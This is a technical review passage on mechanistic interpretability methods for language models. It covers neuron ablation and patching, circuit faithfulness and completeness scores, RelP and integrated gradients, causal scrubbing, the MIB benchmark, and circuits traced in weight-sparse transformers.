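Some individual neurons causally affect the output. Ahmad and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct pairs of statements that differed only in one attribute, which made one statement true and the other false. They replaced the activation of neuron 11065 in layer 18 with its value on the other statement of the pair. The logit difference in favour of the correct verdict, summed over both statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so this neuron accounts for 53% of that difference. In Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two neurons together account for 54–57%.

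This evidence is far stronger than any for neuron 2123, because the swap changes only the information that distinguishes a true statement from its false counterpart. However, the total stayed positive, so on average the model still favoured the correct verdict after the swap. Ahmad and colleagues also kept only pairs that the model had originally judged correctly.

The test swaps activations instead of zeroing them because zero has no fixed meaning. It measures each replacement value on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activation for the statement, −1 is its activation on the twin, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, zeroing the neuron gives −1.5, which removes the signal for "true" and also sends later layers a stronger signal for "false" than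 the twin does. On the false statement, zeroing gives +1.5, which strengthens the correct signal. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives +0.5 on the true statement, leaving half the signal in place.

### The Lion King neurons

Researchers often test neurons in groups, partly because backups can compensate when a single neuron is removed. Cammarata's October 2026 essay for Goodfire gives an example. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

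The comparison with random neurons shows that the group matters more than an arbitrary one, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary, whether a different set would have worked as well, or whether the neurons carry anything specific to the riddle. The example prompted Yavuz (2026) to study these questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each neuron is either included in an intervention or not, which gives $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

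Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B answer ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and picked the 12 neurons whose removal hurt the correct answer most. Zeroing them lowered the logit difference between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect. Zeroing the group was equally effective on rephrased questions and nearly as effective on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons cause the model to answer correctly.

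But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from *other* capital questions, the answer didn't change, even when the correct option on the other question was the opposite letter. The activations were almost the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. They behave like a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Zeroing them removes that constant and damages the answer, but nothing suggests that the neurons carry information about Paris. They might still carry something that all the questions share, such as their format, since swapping activations between similar questions would leave it unchanged.

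The random-neuron control could not have revealed this. It compares the chosen neurons with others under the same ablation, so any group that the model relies on will pass, whatever the model uses it for. Resampling keeps the neurons at normal values and changes only the information they might carry about the particular input.

The other study was more similar to the Goodfire example. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer to the first step is Simba, and the answer to the second is Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly with a sufficient margin, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had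 this effect.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that patching all 12 neurons flips | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer, across questions | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Fewest neurons for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped answers with two subsets that share no neuron and each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These groups do depend on the content of the question. They worked on rephrased versions, but when Yavuz applied them to other two-step questions, the effect was only 9–18% of the original logit difference, compared with 150–190% on their own question. Still, part of the effect is just disruption. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question that doesn't involve Simba also typically removed 85–92% of the logit difference. And when these models fail at a two-step question without any intervention,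 they typically stop at the intermediate answer. A model that answers "Simba" after an intervention may therefore only have failed to complete the second step, so the switch from "Scar" to "Simba" is weaker evidence about what the neurons represent than it first appears.

In the last row of the table, intervening on either of two separate subsets of neurons is enough to change the answer. This is nearly the reverse of a backup, where ablating either neuron does nothing and only ablating both changes the answer. The result in the table can occur when the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose that intervening on each of 12 neurons can take 1 off the logit difference. If the correct answer leads by 2.5, any three neurons will flip it, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If it leads by 7.5, flipping it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap.

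Yavuz's results roughly fit this. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a lead under 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. Whether a group of neurons looks like the only one responsible may therefore depend on how confident the model was. This is separate from the formal proofs that a network can have several valid explanations.

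The results depend on the 12 neurons chosen for each question, and Yavuz drew only one random group per question as a control. Yavuz also didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons directly, but they could be tested the same way, by resampling their activations from other riddles, reporting how small a subset still flips the answer, and giving the model's original margin.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to the Goodfire essay, combine ablation with a test of the neuron's description. They ablate a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then substitute activations that a language model simulated from the description alone. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. This test is more demanding than correlating simulated with real activations, because it weights errors by their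 effect on the model's predictions. But a neuron that hardly affects the output can still score well, because the score measures the share of the damage repaired and not its size.

Tigges and colleagues also found that, in the parts of the model they tested, zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. If more neurons contribute to each output in larger models, removing one will probably reveal even less about what it does.

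## Verifying a circuit from input to output

A test on a single neuron can show that an answer depends on the neuron, but not how the input activated it or what else the answer required. For example, nobody has traced the path from the words of a prompt to the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large. To verify a whole circuit, a researcher has to account for every step from the input tokens to the logits and show that the behaviour doesn't need the rest of the model. The main experiment is therefore to ablate everything *except* the components under study and check whether the behaviour survives.

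Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit from input to output in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit predicts "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". It has 26 attention heads and works in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Other heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

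Even this account is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little damage, but ablating all of those later layers together left GPT-2 unable to do the task. The circuit explains how attention heads pick out the name when the MLP layers are intact, but nobody has explained what those layers contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

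The usual scores compare four versions of the model. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, $m(\bar C)$ its value when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every component under study is ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

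An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (despite the name, a lower completeness score is better). Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit kept, and 1.2 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Both formulas subtract 0.5 because that much of the preference remains with everything ablated, so it can't be attributed to the circuit.

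The two scores add up to 1 here, as they always do when the components' contributions simply add. In that case completeness provides no new information. It becomes useful when components interact:

| How the model works | What the proposed circuit contains | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | Components that supply 80% of the total | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two mechanisms, either of which is enough | One of them | 1 | 1 |
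| Two mechanisms, both of which are necessary | One of them | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the circuit can produce the full behavior on its own, but so can the part the researcher missed, which only the completeness score reveals. The circuit in the third row lacks half the mechanism and still gets a perfect completeness score, so the omission shows up only in the faithfulness score.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter form of completeness. For any set $K$ of the circuit's components, removing $K$ from the circuit should leave about the same logit difference as removing $K$ from the full model. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so they tested only random sets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and sets built up one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible.

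The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. It also did well on the random sets and whole groups, but the targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the name movers, missed the model's logit difference by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The simpler circuit would have looked better on faithfulness alone, but removing whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete.

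A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. Removing any one component should make a noticeable difference, if not on its own then after some set of other components has been removed. Without those other removals, a backup component would look useless. Every head in the name circuit passed this test, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that two published circuits could lose 20% of their edges (connections between components) with little effect on how well they approximated the model. Some later work uses the word more loosely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines minimality as the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

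### Integrated gradients and RelP

Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so researchers usually rank neurons by attribution and keep the top $k$. This requires a good ranking, but as an earlier section explained, a plain gradient estimate can be badly wrong when a nonlinearity lies between the neuron and the output.

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path. If $a_k$ is a neuron's activation on the original input and $a_k'$ its activation on the contrasting input, its attribution is

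$$(a_k-a_k')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\bigg|_{a_k'+\alpha(a_k-a_k')}\,d\alpha,$$

where $f$ is the logit difference. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, and a later ReLU neuron starts to fire once it passes 1, adding 3 to the logit difference per unit. The true effect is 3. The gradient is 0 at the start of the path and 3 at the end, so a plain estimate gives either 0 or 6. The average gradient is 1.5, which gives the right answer, 1.5 × 2 = 3. In practice researchers average over a handful of points, and each needs its own backward pass, so the method is slow and somewhat imprecise.

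Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then treats each nonlinear step as a linear one that gives the same output on this particular input. For example, Swish multiplies its input $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and RelP holds the second factor fixed. At $z=-1.28$, Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would pass nothing back through it. RelP instead uses the fixed factor, 0.22, as the slope, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the actual output.

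Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the residual stream. If the quantities are 5 and 2, their product is 10, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient attributes 10 to each, or 20 in total. RelP therefore halves each attribution so that they sum to 10.

RelP also freezes the divisor in each normalisation and the weights that determine where each head attends. Because it freezes the attention weights, it gives a component no credit for changing where later heads attend. In GPT-2's name circuit, the middle group of heads has this kind of effect, steering the name movers' attention away from "John".

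In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the name task. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the plain gradient method. This is their most striking comparison, but RelP did better across all eight models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

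### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used both methods to look for circuits made of individual neurons. Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, using four kinds of sentence:

| Original opening | Verb | Changed opening | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
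| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The last two are harder because another noun comes between the subject and its verb. For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of openings. They then kept the top $k$, replaced all the others with their averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron at two token positions as two components.

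Earlier circuit studies had compared other methods with "neurons" that were coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector, as in MechaRule. Using the hidden neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the hidden activations, unlike the outputs, have a privileged basis. Consistent with this explanation, attributions vary more among hidden neurons and have more extreme values, so fewer neurons are needed to reach the same total effect.

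With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Hidden activations also outperformed MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models. They still did so in Llama when the researchers ranked neurons without using the changed sentences, and when they ablated with zeros instead of averages.

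This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons controls the choice of verb. Unlike a test on one neuron, it shows that the other neurons can lose all their information about the particular sentence with almost no effect on the average result. But these circuits include only MLP neurons. The attention layers, which have to carry information from the subject to the position where the verb is due, keep running throughout, so the scores verify only part of the mechanism, as with the name circuit.

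Arora and colleagues also examined what the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit respond to in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons at the subject and the word after it were mostly in the middle layers and tended to encode whether the noun was plural. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, just before the verb, the important neurons were in very late layers and tended to encode the form of the verb. One in layer 29 fires before forms of "be" in several languages. This looks like a path from a plural subject to a plural verb, but the descriptions are based on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, which can mislead. The automatic descriptions were also often unhelpful. For one neuron that responds to plural subjects in English, the description includes the Portuguese word "podem".

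### Testing the connections

A list of neurons doesn't show which neurons affect which others, so Arora and colleagues tested the connections separately. They took the top 1,000 neurons and estimated how much of each neuron's attribution arrives through each earlier neuron. For example, if an earlier neuron supplies 1 of a later neuron's activation of 4, and the later neuron's attribution is 2, the edge between them gets a quarter of that attribution, or 0.5. They then kept the strongest edges, dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges, and measured faithfulness again.

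RelP did best here too, but only when it counted direct effects and excluded those passing through intermediate neurons. It reached just over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The paper says this is 10% of the candidates, but it also says there were up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. Either way, the evidence for the connections is much weaker than the evidence for the neurons. Two hundred neurons come close to reproducing the behaviour, while 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons still lose nearly a fifth of it. Each neuron has an average of 100 outgoing edges, far too many to read as a sequence of steps.

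### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues interpret the agreement circuits only roughly, although the circuits score well. Their other main example has a clear interpretation, but they verified it less completely. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to the capital of Texas. An earlier study had used cross-layer transcoders to find these steps in a different model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether they also appear in ordinary neurons.

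They kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, then removed 12 by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many positions. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To test the clusters, they multiplied each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the cluster represents Texas. Scaling could change the top prediction for every cluster except "state", so the test doesn't support that cluster's supposed role.

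Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had an especially large effect within the "say a capital" cluster. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Showing the same specific effect on many questions is much better evidence than a good description. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, found a comparable neuron in Gemma-2-2B. Changing that neuron alone raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4% on a prompt whose answer was "Austin", but this result comes from only one pair of prompts.

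The six clusters still don't amount to a verified circuit. Arora and colleagues support them with steering rather than faithfulness and completeness scores, and they leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. They also chose the other 23 by their descriptions, so the match between the clusters and the earlier study's categories partly reflects that selection. The 12 always-active neurons removed at the start carry little information about Dallas, but the model may still need them to answer at all.

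In their study of addition, they searched for neurons with a particular role without relying on the neurons' descriptions. They ran 10,000 sums and checked which neurons' attributions depended on the last digit of the answer. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 picked out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, although its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. As a control, they repeated the search using remainders after division by other numbers from 2 to 9. They found almost no strong matches except for 2 and 5, which divide 10. If the matches were due to chance, the other divisors should have produced them too.

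### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness and completeness test whether the right components are in the circuit, but not whether the researcher has described them correctly. Suppose the invented question-mark neuron from the first section fires only after complete questions that begin with "who". A researcher who describes it as firing after *all* complete questions would get the same scores as one who describes it correctly, because the ablations don't use the description.

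Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, introduced a way to test an explanation of a circuit from input to output. The researcher first draws the explanation as a diagram of what each component computes and from what. The method then replaces activations in every way that should preserve the model's behavior if the diagram is right. A component that supposedly computes some property can take its activation from any other input with the same value of that property, and a component that supposedly doesn't matter can take its activation from any input at all. The method works backwards from the output, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

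For the question-mark neuron, the mistaken description implies that all complete questions are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing might therefore replace the neuron's activation on "Who left" with its activation on "Where is it", which is zero. The model would then no longer predict a question mark, which would expose the mistake.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation had three parts. According to the first, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The other two parts described how the heads obtain this information. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, combining the first part with one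 of the others preserved 88% or 84%, depending on which was used. Combining all three preserved 72%. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

A well-known explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" the next time it sees "A", did worse under this method. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simple account of how attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the heads compare three tokens instead of one and information can take several other routes. The simple account was partly right, but a test that only removed the heads would not have shown how much it left out.

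Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one a component responds to. It can also overrate an explanation that omits components which normally work against the behaviour, since scrambling them may improve performance and hide losses elsewhere. Because it allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value of a property, graded quantities are awkward to test.

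Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the method and the name circuit, later gave three main reasons: it is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether their explanations are faithful. Shlegeris thinks the explanations look bad because they are bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of some toy models had held up quite well under the test.

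### The same circuit with different scores

All these tests replace activations, and the choice of replacement can change the result a great deal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they ablated at every token position, and which replacement values they used.

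Miller and colleagues then retested the name circuit, whose original score was 87%. The score could exceed 100% or fall below zero, depending on the procedure. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads, and replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, scored well over 100%, meaning that it favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Something outside the circuit must therefore normally weaken that preference.

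Averaging hides further variation, since the circuit's scores on many individual sentences were far from its average score. The average also depends on whether we divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit recovers 98% of the model's logit difference if we average first and then divide, but 538% if we divide first and then average.

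These disagreements are partly about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a program compiled it into the weights. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct, because resampling tests what the model needs to distinguish one input from another, while zero ablation tests what it needs to run at all. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

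Some findings are more robust. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with zeros, averages, resampled values and random noise, and the chance of ranking a real backup above another head stayed between 94% and 97%. Some newer studies make such checks routine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with averages instead of zeros, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) checked its selected heads under removal and two kinds of patching.

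### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

An average score can also hide a whole class of behaviour. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For the 26-head name circuit, they got the following results with three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement value | Faithfulness | Same choice as the model when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
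|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from a sentence with three different names | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constant trained to match the full model's output | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit disagrees with one of GPT-2's mistakes, it gives the right answer. With averages, the circuit is right in about 85% of the cases GPT-2 gets wrong, which is a flaw in an explanation of how GPT-2 behaves. This flaw barely affects measured faithfulness because the mistakes are so rare. In one test set, GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 sentences.

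Circuits found by automatic methods had the same weakness. With averages, they and the manual circuit matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The gap appeared even with methods that search for circuits matching the model's full output, including pruning, which can also produce false circuits. Because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance might reverse, Zhang and colleagues also compared them with correct answers that were equally close. The gap remained for every circuit in the name task, though it shrank in several others.

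Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the manual circuit's missing components by adding 63 combinations of head and position. This raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors on new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did worse, as did simply biasing the output. In some cases, the researchers could trace how an omitted head changed which name the name movers copied. These heads had looked dispensable because they were rarely needed in the original test.

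### What a benchmark can standardise

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the choice of ablation in advance. It pairs every test input with a specific contrasting input, which supplies the replacement values. The benchmark covers the name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with a private test set to discourage tuning. Fixing the ablation makes methods comparable, but their scores still depend on it. Methods that searched with the same contrasting inputs generally beat versions that used averages, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

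The benchmark also separates two things that researchers had both called faithfulness. One is how well a circuit performs the task, and the other is how closely it matches the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 is better than one with 1.0 by the first standard and worse by the second. To avoid depending on one arbitrary circuit size, *MIB* measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

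$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures any departure from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is ideal. Random circuits in Llama 3.1 8B have a CMD of about 0.74. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on this benchmark and got an average CMD of 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients. RelP therefore also works well for larger components (whole attention heads and MLP layers), although a plain gradient method matched its average.

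Very small circuits have little effect on CMD, because sizes up to 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards would still score about 0.07. For someone who wants a circuit small enough to understand, the faithfulness at one small size is more informative than the area under the whole curve.

The scores also depend on averages over examples, and some components look important only on a particular sample. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used *MIB*, found that the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable contributions.

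None of these scores shows whether a method has found the mechanism the model uses, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a model trained to do the name task with a known circuit. The best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patching each edge exactly, without gradient approximation, scored only 28%. They ran that method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score. The method also tests each edge alone, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

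## A circuit traced in full, and the dispute over it

The circuits in the previous section came mostly from dense models, in which nearly every weight is non-zero, and each account left out part of the mechanism, such as the MLP or attention layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tracing easier by training language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow. They then traced one behaviour from the input token to the logits, including attention. Within three months, a replication presented evidence that their extraction method can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

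### Training with few connections

The models have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Training starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the number of non-zero weights allowed, usually over the first half of the run. It keeps the largest weights in each matrix and zeroes the rest, but leaves every neuron at least four non-zero weights, because neurons with fewer connections are more likely to stop firing altogether.

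Unlike the architecture of a dense model, sparse weights also give the residual stream a privileged basis (a preferred set of axes), because rotating the stream and its matrices would replace the zeros with nonzero numbers. One coordinate of the stream, called a "channel", can then carry a concept much as a neuron can.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues note that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult.

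### Pruning a model down to a circuit

Even a sparse model does many things at once, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python code-completion tasks. In one, the model has to end a list with the correct number of closing brackets, either one or two. In another, it has to follow a variable called `current` with `.add` if the variable holds a set or `+=` if it holds a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. That part consists of nodes. A node can be a neuron, a channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it, or one coordinate of the vectors inside an attention head. Pruning gives every node a switch, which has the same setting for all prompts and all token positions. A node that is switched off takes its average activation over the training data. The procedure then adjusts the switches by gradient descent to minimise

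$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes switched on}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a node. Finally, it chooses the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss. Because every circuit has to do its task equally well, the sizes of circuits from different models are comparable. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict text equally well.

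Learned switches produced far smaller circuits than the usual method in dense models, which ranks nodes by attribution and keeps the top ones. The search is also much more thorough, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to tune the settings. Because the pruned models' probabilities were often badly calibrated, Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and an offset to each circuit's logits after pruning. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

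### How the model closes a string

A Python string has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. To predict the closing mark, the model has to locate the opening one, which may be many tokens back, and identify its kind. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how one of the sparse models does this.

The embedding puts single and double opening quotation marks into separate channels of the residual stream. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. A quote detector responds to either kind of mark, and a quote-type neuron distinguishes double marks from single ones. Nothing further happens until layer 10, where an attention head retrieves the information.

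An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position's value gets in the weighted average that the head outputs. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote-type neuron supplies the value, and the query is essentially constant. The head therefore attends to the quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

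An example with invented numbers shows why the circuit needs both neurons. Suppose the head attends to ten tokens, including the opening mark. The match score is 6 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, so the mark gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+9)=0.98$. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for all other tokens, the head outputs +0.98 or −0.98. Without the detector, all ten positions get a weight of 0.1 and the output shrinks to ±0.1, and without the quote-type neuron, the output is 0 for both kinds of string.

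The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It implements a decision rule ("if a double mark opened the string, close it with a double mark"), but neither neuron implements the rule alone. Both neurons are in the earliest MLP layer and establish whether a double mark opened the string. The attention head then promotes the matching closing mark. A search for neurons in late layers that promote particular tokens would therefore have missed these two.

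### Testing the quote circuit

OpenAI reports that these connections are sufficient, because the circuit still does the task after the rest of the model is removed, and necessary, because deleting the circuit's few edges from the full model makes the model fail. In the previous section's terms, the first result corresponds to high faithfulness and the second to a low completeness score.

Two other checks used the training data instead of the task. Gao and colleagues replaced the head's query with a constant everywhere, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while the corresponding zero ablation raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore avoids about 82% of the loss increase that the ablation causes. They also looked at a channel that the head writes to, and found that its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero outside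 strings, even in code unrelated to the task. They chose this channel as an example and warn that not all nodes are so clean.

The circuits fail causal scrubbing, the stricter test from the previous section. For some tasks, swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing changes the result. Giving the supposedly irrelevant nodes random values from the training data was also a much harder test than giving them averages. Gao and colleagues defend averages by arguing that unusual states should hurt a model's performance much more often than help it, so a circuit that still performs well is unlikely to look better than it is.

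They also explain why they don't patch in activations from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name differs from pair to pair. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so it can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

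### A prediction about long lists

The circuit for closing brackets gives better evidence because it predicted a mistake. The choice between one closing bracket and two depends on how deeply the list is nested. An early attention head weights all earlier tokens roughly equally, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the context. It writes this average to channel 1249, and a later head in effect compares it with a threshold.

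An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the input. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model classifies a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with the same two open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

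The full model does make this mistake. When Gao and colleagues made nested lists very long, it predicted a single bracket, and the errors tracked the activation of channel 1249. They also caused the opposite error, a double bracket after a flat list, by putting a misleading comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made errors on long lists too, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. The match with the channel's activation makes it less likely that the small model failed on long lists for some other reason. Unlike a faithfulness score, this test runs the full model on inputs the researchers chose because the explanation predicted errors on them.

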